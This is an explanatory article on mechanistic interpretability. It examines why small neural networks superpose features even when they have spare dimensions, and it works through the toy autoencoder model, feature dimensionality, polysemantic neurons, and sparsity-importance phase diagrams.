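# Why small neural networks superpose features even when they have spare dimensions

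## Features, directions and spare dimensions

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents several features of the input along overlapping directions, so that a reading of one feature also picks up traces of others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations, usually attribute superposition to a shortage of dimensions. If the data contain more features than the layer has dimensions, some features have to share. Yet small networks with more dimensions than features sometimes finish training with overlapping features too. A shortage cannot explain those cases, so anyone who wants to trace how such a network computes its answers has to look for another cause first.

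### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. A layer of width m produces m numbers, so it represents each input as a point, or vector, in an m-dimensional space. If the layer applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, researchers call its units neurons.

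A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is French" or "the picture contains a dog". A more precise definition has been hard to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the standard reference on the subject, considers three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. It uses the third, while conceding that it is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a causal condition: strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it.

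Most work on superposition assumes that each feature has a direction. When feature i is active with strength xᵢ, it adds xᵢ times a fixed vector wᵢ to the activations, and the activations h are the sum over all n features:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

The vector wᵢ is the feature direction. A well-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Researchers dispute how far the assumption that concepts have such directions extends. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all concepts have them, from a weak version, that only some do, and they list substantial evidence against the strong version. Toy experiments mostly avoid the dispute because the experimenter decides what the features are.

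The simplest way to read feature i back from h is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ. If wᵢ has length 1, this gives

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

The term xᵢ is the signal. The sum is interference, the error that other active features cause when their directions overlap with wᵢ. Directions at right angles (orthogonal) have a dot product of 0 and do not interfere. If the unit vectors for features 1 and 2 are 60 degrees apart, their dot product is 0.5, so when feature 2 is active at strength 1 and feature 1 is absent, the reading for feature 1 is 0.5 instead of 0.

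A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions. If a weighted sum of non-zero, mutually orthogonal vectors, c₁w₁ + … + cₖwₖ, equals zero, then its dot product with each wⱼ is also zero. That dot product is cⱼ‖wⱼ‖², because the other terms vanish, so every cⱼ must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and an m-dimensional space contains at most m linearly independent vectors. A feature has a dedicated dimension if its direction is orthogonal to those of all other features. All n features can have one if m is at least n, and the layer has spare dimensions if m is greater than n.

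If directions only need to be nearly orthogonal, the number that can fit in m dimensions grows exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues therefore thought it plausible that wide layers hold far more features than dimensions, with a little interference between each pair of features.

### The toy model

To study this under controlled conditions, Elhage and colleagues built a very small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. Each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The activation probability p is small for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. A matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses the input to m dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back:

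h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The biases b are n constants that the network learns along with W. Training minimises the squared error between input and output, with a weight Iᵢ, the importance, on each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The n-by-n matrix WᵀW shows how all the features are arranged. Its i-th diagonal entry is the squared length of wᵢ, which is close to 1 if the network stores feature i and close to 0 if it drops it. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ, which is zero only if the two features do not overlap. The same entries give each feature's "feature dimensionality", the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself.

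Without the ReLU, the best solution gives dedicated dimensions to the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU makes sharing dimensions worthwhile because it removes negative interference. If two features form an antipodal pair, with w₂ = −w₁, and only feature 2 is active, the reading for feature 1 is negative and the ReLU corrects it to zero. Errors arise only when both features are active, which is rare if both are sparse. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, though it also shrinks the signal.

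In one demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of unequal importance with only two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was active a fifth of the time, the model represented four of them as two antipodal pairs. When each was active a tenth of the time, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. The paper's phase diagrams show similar changes in other small cases, which also have fewer dimensions than features.

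### The capacity intuition

Results like these suggest that features share dimensions if and only if there are fewer dimensions than features. The workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes a version of this idea as the "classic origin story", in which a network has more features than neurons and so must assign unrelated features to the same neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats neuron sharing as a possibly efficient code "under dimension pressure".

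A layer with m dimensions that represents more than m features must let some of them overlap. But a network can also leave features out, so a shortage of dimensions does not by itself force overlap. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active per input. In narrow layers, many features ended up with vectors close to zero, even though every feature had the same statistics. The remaining features still outnumbered the dimensions at every width tested.

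The converse, that features do not share dimensions when there are enough for all of them, is the claim that matters for a layer with spare dimensions. The toy model supports it under some conditions. If m is at least n, the network can make all the feature directions orthogonal and of length 1. WᵀW is then the identity matrix, and with zero biases the output equals the input and the loss is zero. If the features are also independent, zero loss requires these directions and zero biases. Independence means that some inputs have all n features active, and on those inputs a perfect output is positive everywhere, so the ReLU has no effect. WᵀWx + b can equal x on all of them only if WᵀW is the identity and b is zero.

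The overlap therefore disappears if the features are independent, the network is wide enough and training reaches this minimum. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) observed this result in autoencoders with 12 features. Narrow versions stored the features in overlapping arrangements, but at width m = 12 the weights converged to the identity, even though the features were correlated.

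The intuition can fail when any of these conditions is not met. For example, two features are not independent if they never occur in the same input. An antipodal pair then reconstructs both perfectly, so separating them would not lower the loss, however many dimensions are unused.

### Two definitions of superposition

Whether a network can superpose features when it has spare dimensions depends partly on how superposition is defined. Elhage and colleagues write that "superposition simply means that there are more features than dimensions". By that definition, a layer with more dimensions than features (m > n) is never in superposition, whatever the angles between its feature directions.

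Under a second criterion in the same paper, a representation is in superposition if the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. The two criteria do not always give the same result. Two features in an antipodal pair give a WᵀW with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which has no inverse, even in a layer with three dimensions. Two features with unit directions 60 degrees apart also interfere, but their WᵀW has an inverse, so they do not meet the second criterion. A representation that drops a single feature does meet it, even if no features overlap, because the dropped feature puts a row of zeros into the matrix.

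Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. The interference condition requires each feature in the set to have a non-zero dot product with at least one other. The recoverability condition requires a single decoder, meaning any function from the activations back to feature values x̂ᵢ, that reconstructs every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε:

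Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²] / Var[xᵢ] ≥ 1 − ε

Here E is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the feature's average. Recoverability excludes useless overlaps. If w₁ and w₂ are identical, the layer records only the sum of the two features, and in general no decoder can separate them.

Prieto and colleagues state their definition of superposition for layers with fewer dimensions than features, but neither of its conditions requires this. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and point out that it can hold for a set of m features or fewer. It therefore makes sense to ask about superposition in layers with spare dimensions. From here on, "superposition" means that features have overlapping directions from which a decoder can still read them.

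How much error an overlap causes depends on the decoder. For an antipodal pair of features that are either 0 or 1, Shi and colleagues calculate that a ReLU decoder achieves R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that each feature is active. This is about 0.95 when p is 5%. No linear decoder gets above 0.5, however sparse the features are. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart instead, a linear decoder can recover both features exactly by solving two equations in two unknowns, but only if it can read along directions other than the features' own. The toy model can't, because it uses W for both storage and reading. In a layer with spare dimensions, then, overlap need not destroy any information, but it does distort every reading along a feature's own direction.

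### Overlapping features and polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition can produce such neurons, but a neuron can also be polysemantic in a layer whose feature directions don't overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "the text is French" and "the text mentions a dog". If French has the direction (1, 0) and dog has (0, 1), each neuron tracks one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes French to (0.71, 0.71) and dog to (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now react to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is still zero, so each feature can be read exactly along its own direction, and there is no superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between polysemanticity and superposition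 with two diagrams, one with rotated directions and one with overlapping directions, and the neurons are polysemantic in both.

A rotation changes what each neuron responds to but not the angles between features, so a test for superposition has to measure the angles. This matters especially in the toy model's compressed layer, where no nonlinear function acts on the m numbers one at a time, so nothing encourages features to align with individual units. In a layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron, the neuron axes are special, and features have some tendency to align with them.

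### Why circuit discovery depends on storage

A circuit is a set of features or neurons, and the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual workflow for finding circuits. A researcher collects inputs that exercise one task, then runs an algorithm that scores the network's connections and returns a small subset of them. The researcher then disables everything outside the subset, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the network still performs the task, the circuit counts as a faithful explanation. Some searches look for large components that suffice for a general ability, while others, Barez and colleagues note, follow individual features through the network for a single input.

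Both kinds of search depend on how the network stores its features. A neuron that responds to both French and dogs may belong in a circuit for French, but including it also includes its connections related to dogs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that polysemantic components blur the boundaries of circuits for this reason. Overlapping directions cause trouble even when a researcher has identified every feature correctly. A later neuron that reads along w₁ also picks up feature 2 in proportion to w₁ · w₂, so the weights show a connection from feature 2 that may serve no purpose, called an interference weight. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats these weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model.

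*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a trained model that completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE piece by piece and correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A person reading circuits off the largest weights would start with this connection, even though it makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The model has 4,096 word pieces and only 256 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is a natural explanation for the false connection, but it can't explain the same kind of connection in a layer with dimensions to spare.

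### Possible causes

When features are sparse or unimportant, the loss barely penalises an overlap, because the resulting errors are rare or add little to the loss. Training may also stop before the directions have separated, or the training set may be too small to include inputs on which the overlap causes errors. Random initial weights can assign two features to the same neuron by chance, and, according to *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, regularisation or noise during training can then lead to lasting neuron sharing. If features tend to occur together, overlapping directions can help to reconstruct them, and Prieto and colleagues found such arrangements more often in models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Dimensions that look spare may also already be in use, because a layer that computes new features as well as storing existing ones can need more neurons than storage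 alone would.

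## Testing whether features overlap or neurons merely mix them

These explanations apply only if the feature directions overlap, and polysemantic neurons don't establish that they do. To check, a researcher can measure, in order, the feature directions, the dot products between them, the length of each direction, its feature dimensionality, and the number of dimensions the directions occupy together.

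### Obtaining the directions

In the toy model, the feature directions are the columns of W. In other networks, researchers have to estimate them from inputs whose features they know. A simple estimate is the average activation on inputs with the feature minus the average on inputs without it. This estimate can be inaccurate when features are correlated. Suppose that feature 2 is present in half of the inputs with feature 1 but in only a tenth of the others. The difference of averages for feature 1 is then w₁ + 0.4w₂, which overlaps with w₂ even if w₁ does not. Regressing the activations on all the labelled features at once avoids this error, as long as every correlated feature is labelled.

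A linear probe, which predicts a feature from a weighted sum of the activations, is less suitable. Its weights give the direction for reading a feature, which can differ from the direction that stores it. If two features are stored in directions 60 degrees apart, the probes that recover them exactly have weight vectors 120 degrees apart. A feature can also be present even if a probe predicts it poorly, because no linear probe reads an antipodal pair (two features stored in opposite directions) well.

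The matrix WᵀW contains the inner product of every pair of feature directions. Inner products between estimated directions are rarely exactly zero, so it helps to estimate the directions separately on two halves of the data and compare the results. For comparison, two random unit vectors in m dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√m in size, or 0.22 when m is 20.

The diagonal of WᵀW gives each feature's squared length, which is near zero for features the toy model has dropped. Elhage and colleagues use the sum of these squared lengths as a rough count of the features the model represents. Dropped features should be excluded before the next measurement, which can misclassify them.

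### Computing feature dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features, including feature i itself, extend along its direction. Since ŵᵢ · wⱼ equals (wᵢ · wⱼ)/‖wᵢ‖, multiplying the top and bottom by ‖wᵢ‖² gives a version that uses only the entries of WᵀW:

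Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The term for j = i in the sum is ‖wᵢ‖⁴. If all the other terms are zero, the feature has a dedicated dimension and Dᵢ is 1. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, the partner contributes (−1)², so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle of unit vectors 120 degrees apart, each of the other two contributes (−1/2)², so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

| Arrangement of unit vectors | Inner products | Dᵢ | Sum of Dᵢ | Dimensions in use |
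|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dedicated features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Antipodal pair | −1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | −1/2 | 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Pair 60 degrees apart | 1/2 | 4/5 | 8/5 | 2 |

Scherlis and colleagues call the same quantity capacity and interpret it as the squared correlation between a feature and its linear reading, wᵢ · h. For independent features with equal variance, half of the variance in a reading from an antipodal pair therefore comes from the other feature.

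The number of dimensions in use is the rank of W, or in practice the number of its singular values clearly above zero. The Dᵢ can't add up to more than this. To see why, let G = WᵀW and let P be the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the rows of W. Then PG = G, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Gᵢᵢ² ≤ Pᵢᵢ(G²)ᵢᵢ. Therefore Dᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ, and the diagonal entries of P add up to the rank.

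In a layer with spare dimensions, a rank smaller than the number of represented features means that the network has compressed them despite having room. If the rank equals the number of represented features but some Dᵢ are below 1, as for the pair 60 degrees apart, the feature directions are not all orthogonal, but the network has not compressed them.

### A blind spot for short directions

Feature dimensionality can fail to reflect a direction's length. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) gives an example of three features in two dimensions, with directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶). The third direction is negligibly short, yet Bal gives its feature dimensionality as exactly 1.

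That result comes from an error in Bal's printed formula, which has ‖wᵢ‖² instead of ‖wᵢ‖⁴ in the numerator. The two versions agree for directions of length 1 but not for short ones. Here ‖w₃‖⁴ is 4 × 10⁻²⁴ and the sum of squared inner products is about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the correct score is about 2 × 10⁻¹², effectively zero.

A dropped feature can score as dedicated, but only if its short direction is orthogonal to all the others. If the layer has a third dimension and w₃ is (0, 0, 10⁻⁶), then D₃ = 10⁻²⁴/10⁻²⁴ = 1. As Scherlis and colleagues note, changing the length of such a direction doesn't affect its score. The problem is particularly relevant to layers with spare dimensions, because training may leave a trace of a dropped feature along one of them. Bal's classification checks the lengths only of features that score below 0.1, so it would miss this case.

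Low scores need the same check, because a feature can score low even when the model represents it. When Bal trained the toy model on 160 very sparse features with 20 dimensions, every feature scored about 0.08, but their average squared length was about 1.4, so the model had not dropped them all. With that many features in 20 dimensions, the average score cannot exceed 0.125.

### Rotated features

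The same measurements distinguish superposition from a mere rotation. In the earlier example, a 45-degree turn moved the French direction to (0.71, 0.71) and the dog direction to (−0.71, 0.71). A French text without a dog then produces the activations (0.71, 0.71), and an English text with a dog produces (−0.71, 0.71). A French text with a dog produces (0, 1.41), so the first neuron is at zero when both features are present. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the inner product of the two directions is

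0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0

Both features have a dimensionality of 1. Reading the activations (0, 1.41) along the French direction gives 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, the correct value.

The calculation also shows that overlapping features always share a neuron. To get the inner product, we multiply the two features' weights on each neuron and add up the results, so the total can be non-zero only if at least one neuron has non-zero weights for both features. Features that share a neuron don't always overlap, because positive and negative terms can cancel. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a similar rule from a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda: superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity, "but not the other way round".

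This cancellation requires negative numbers, which a ReLU removes. If a ReLU acts on the two neurons, the English text with a dog produces (0, 0.71) instead of (−0.71, 0.71), and its inner product with the French activations is 0.5. The French text with a dog still produces (0, 1.41), which now matches the output for a dog feature of twice the strength without French. The features are thus orthogonal before the ReLU and overlap after it. More generally, if activations are never negative and are zero when no feature is active, two features that activate the same neuron have a positive inner product. A report of overlap should therefore state whether the researcher measured it before or after the activation function.

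### Whether entangled solutions are the default

In *Superposition Without Compression*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Butterworth (2025) argued that polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network is too small. On this view, superposition may be the default even when capacity is sufficient, because disentangled solutions fill only a tiny fraction of the low-loss space. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the post seemed to equate superposition with polysemanticity. Butterworth thanked Bushnaq for the correction and promised to update the post.

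In the toy model with independent features and m = n, the loss is zero exactly when WᵀW is the identity and the biases are zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying W by any orthogonal matrix O leaves the model's output unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. For two features in two dimensions, the zero-loss solutions form two circles, one of rotations and one of reflections. Only eight points on these circles give each neuron a single feature. For 12 features in 12 dimensions, the zero-loss solutions form a 66-dimensional set, and those that give each neuron a single feature are isolated points in it.

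Plain gradient descent does not favour those points. If the initial weights are drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero, every rotation of a final solution is as likely as the solution itself, so exact alignment has probability zero. Butterworth's argument is therefore correct about polysemanticity, but it does not apply to superposition, because the features are orthogonal in all these solutions. Butterworth wrote of low loss, not zero loss, and some low-loss solutions do contain overlaps. But how much overlap is possible at a given loss depends on the sparsity and importance of the features, and cannot be determined by counting rotations.

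### What singles out the neuron axes

Unless something singles out the neuron axes, we should therefore expect polysemantic neurons, and they are not evidence of a shortage of dimensions. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately is the most common way to single them out. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the toy model's compressed layer, with 10 features and five neurons, they found neurons that represented one feature each, although more neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser. But a ReLU does not guarantee that features align with neurons. When the compressed layer also had biases, training made them all positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

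*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides evidence that the activation function, rather than the neurons as such, influences which directions activations align with. In one experiment, a network with 24 neurons learned to classify handwritten digits. It applied tanh, which squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, along 48 chosen directions instead of along the neuron axes. After training, the activations aligned with the chosen directions and not with the neurons.

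A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), lists the optimiser and the connections between neurons as other possible influences. Adam, for example, rescales the update to each weight separately, so the symmetry argument for plain gradient descent does not apply to it. Some forms of regularisation, such as a penalty on the absolute values of the activations, also treat the neuron axes differently from other directions.

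Mixed neurons in a ReLU layer therefore need an explanation, but the reason may be that the computation requires them rather than that the layer lacks dimensions. For instance, a layer can multiply x and y using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The weights of x and y on these neurons are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal.

### False alarms from word forms and random directions

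A neuron can also look polysemantic because the researcher has chosen the wrong labels. For example, a neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "savings bank" may represent a single feature, the presence of the word "bank", rather than two unrelated concepts.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words and nine language models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences, covering all four combinations of same or different target word and same or different meaning. In all nine models, one word with two meanings produced more similar activations than two words with a shared meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. Among the GPT-2 neurons that responded most reliably to a particular word, 67.3% barely distinguished between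 its senses.

The same confusion affects sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. Between 18% and 36% of the autoencoder features that were active for the ambiguous words blended the words' senses. One feature responded similarly to both senses of 232 words.

When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word forms in GPT-2, most of the flagged neurons kept the label. Only 6.5% lost it in one layer, and 10.4% on average across layers. The true share that should lose it may be higher, because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The study compared neurons, not feature directions, so it can't show how many of the remaining cases involve superposition.

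Researchers commonly label a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined this practice by running sentences from four collections of text through BERT, an early language model. For each of 25 final-layer neurons and 33 random directions, they took the ten sentences from one collection with the highest activations. They added 29 random sets of ten sentences as a baseline. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random. Both found one for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets.

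The patterns also changed with the text. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about song meanings in one collection and to sentences that begin with a date in another. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences near each other, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be related. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one collection to the next.

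No activation function acts on the coordinates of BERT's final layer one at a time, so there was little reason to expect its neurons to be more meaningful than random directions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ReLU neurons. Random controls are still useful for newer methods. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Before treating a direction as a feature because its top examples look coherent, a researcher should label random directions from the same layer in the same way, using more than one dataset.

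## Predicting when overlap pays: feature sparsity and importance

The loss may explain why feature directions overlap. In a layer with too few dimensions, a network can either drop some features or let features interfere, and both options cause errors. Which option causes less error depends mainly on how sparse and how important the features are. Calculating these errors also gives a prediction for layers with spare dimensions.

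### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, a layer with one dimension and two independent, equally important features that each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

One option is to store feature 1 exactly and drop feature 2. If the output for feature 2 is always 0, it is wrong by 1 whenever feature 2 is active, so the average loss is p.

The other option is an antipodal pair, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The layer then stores h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2:

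| Active features | h | Outputs | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| Only feature 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| Only feature 2 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | p² |

When two features overlap, errors occur only when both are active, because they cancel out. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the average loss is 2p², compared with p for dropping one feature. Overlap therefore gives a lower loss whenever p is below 1/2. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the loss is 0.005 with overlap and 0.05 with one feature dropped.

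Shi and colleagues add that the best constant output for a dropped feature is its average, p, rather than 0. This reduces the loss to p(1 − p), so the pair as described has the lower loss only when p is below 1/3. But the pair can also be improved by giving both directions squared length 1 − b and setting both biases to b. The outputs are still correct when one feature is active, as long as b is at most 1/2, and each output is b instead of 0 when h is 0. The best choice is b = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which gives a loss of 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This is below p(1 − p) for every p under 1/2, so the threshold returns to 1/2 when both options are optimized. At p = 0.4, for example, the pair's loss falls from 0.32 to 0.22, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.24.

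The R² scores given earlier for the two decoders follow from the same example. With the plain ReLU decoder, each feature in the pair has a mean squared error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p). A linear probe predicts x₁ as a linear function of h, so its best R² is the squared correlation between them. The covariance of x₁ and h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), which makes that R² 1/2 at every p.

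### Benefit and interference

With more features, the same two costs appear as separate terms in the loss. For a version of the toy model without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss roughly as

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. The second sum is the interference. In a linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions always increases the interference by at least as much as it reduces the first sum.

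To see what the ReLU changes, they group inputs by how many features are active. When features are very sparse, inputs with no active features or just one dominate the average. If feature i is the only active one and has strength 1, the loss summed over all choices of i is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

A negative dot product now adds nothing to the second sum, unless a positive bias outweighs it. It does increase the error on inputs with several active features, but as features become sparser, these inputs become rare faster than single-feature inputs do.

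*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on how much a similar model can gain from overlap. The model has no biases, its features are equally important and take positive and negative values symmetrically, and it raises each output to an odd power a instead of applying a ReLU. Compared with outputting zeros, orthogonal directions lower the loss by an amount of order pm. If a is 1, the model is linear and overlapping directions do no better. For higher powers and very sparse features, overlapping directions can lower the loss by an amount of order pmᵃ.

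With a = 3 and ten dimensions, that difference is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. The upper and lower bounds match only when p is below about m⁻ᵃ, which is one in a thousand here. The theorem also requires more than mᵃ features, so it describes severe shortages of dimensions and does not cover layers with spare ones.

### Phase diagrams

To find out when each option occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with two features and one dimension. They kept the importance of one feature at 1, varied that of the other, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

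The resulting phase diagram has three regions. If the extra feature is dense and relatively unimportant, the network drops it. If the extra feature is dense and relatively important, the network gives it the only dimension and drops the other feature. If both features are sparse enough, the network stores them as an antipodal pair.

A calculation like the one above shows how importance moves the borders. Active features in this experiment take random values between 0 and 1. Dropping an active feature costs 1/3 on average, before weighting by importance. When both members of an antipodal pair are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, which costs 1/6 per feature on average. Let I be the importance of the extra feature. Without biases, dropping the less important feature costs min(1, I) × p/3, and the pair costs (1 + I)p²/6. The pair is cheaper when

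p < 2 min(1, I)/(1 + I)

If the extra feature is a tenth or ten times as important as the other, sharing is better only when p is below about 0.18. If I is 0.5, sharing is better when p is below 0.67. Two features are therefore most likely to share when their importance is similar. When one is much more important, even rare errors on it outweigh the value of keeping the other.

At equal importance, this formula favours the pair over dropping a feature at every p below 1. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases and found another option. When both features are dense and important, the best weights for both are close to 1/√2, so their directions are the same instead of opposite. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime.

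In this arrangement both outputs are the average of the two features, and the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal pair, with a loss of p²/3, is better only when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. The confused arrangement has overlapping directions but is not superposition, because no decoder can recover the two features from their sum. Finding two dense, independent features along the same direction therefore doesn't show that the network can distinguish them.

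Elhage and colleagues describe the borders as a phase change, because the best arrangement jumps from one type to another where their losses cross. In McGrath's exact solution, however, some of the changes are gradual, which explains a blurred area where the three regions meet. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss also has two separate minima, and the better one can be harder for training to reach.

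The second phase diagram has three features and two dimensions. The network can pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. The same calculation gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6 for the first option and p²/3 for the second. If the extra feature is more important than the others, the second option has the lower loss.

The same pattern held in larger models. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before. When features were dense, the network represented only the five most important. As features became sparser, the less important ones began to form antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along the same dimension. The most important features kept dedicated dimensions the longest, but at the highest sparsity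 they shared dimensions too.

The number of features per dimension matters too. Bal trained models with 20 dimensions and two, four or eight times as many equally important features. The more features there were per dimension, the less sparse they had to be before sharing became dominant.

The borders between the phases depend on the network. Kshitij Sachan, who co-wrote the capacity paper with Scherlis and colleagues, reproduced both phase diagrams and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions.

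### Dividing a limited number of dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues treat the choice as a problem of dividing limited capacity among features. Each feature has a capacity Cᵢ between 0 and 1, which is the same quantity as feature dimensionality, and the capacities sum to at most m. They assume that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss.

If a network could lower its loss by moving a hundredth of a dimension from one feature to another, its current division of capacity is not optimal. At the optimum, giving a little more capacity to any feature that shares dimensions must therefore lower the loss by the same amount. This marginal benefit may be higher for a feature with a dedicated dimension, since its capacity can't go above 1, and lower for a dropped feature.

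Whether any features share dimensions depends on how the benefit changes as a feature gets more capacity. If the first tenth of a dimension helps more than the last, spreading dimensions across many features makes sense. If each additional tenth helps more than the one before, the best solution gives each feature either a whole dimension or none, so no features share.

To find out when each case applies, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that computes a function of its features instead of copying them. The correct output is a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², and vᵢ acts as the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up the results and a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

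L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where k is the average of xᵢ⁴. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 this is the kurtosis, which is high if most of the variance comes from rare, large values. The first sum measures errors in each feature's own contribution. The second measures interference, in this case products such as x₁x₂ that appear in the network's output but not in the correct one. The higher the kurtosis, the less interference matters in comparison.

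The marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is 2(‖wᵢ‖²/Cᵢ)². If the direction always has the best length for its capacity, the ratio ‖wᵢ‖²/Cᵢ goes from (k − 1)vᵢ/2 near zero capacity to vᵢ when the feature has a whole dimension. These two values are equal when k is 3. When k is above 3, the marginal benefit falls as capacity grows, so features can share dimensions. If k is 3 or less, the best allocation gives each of the m most important features its own dimension.

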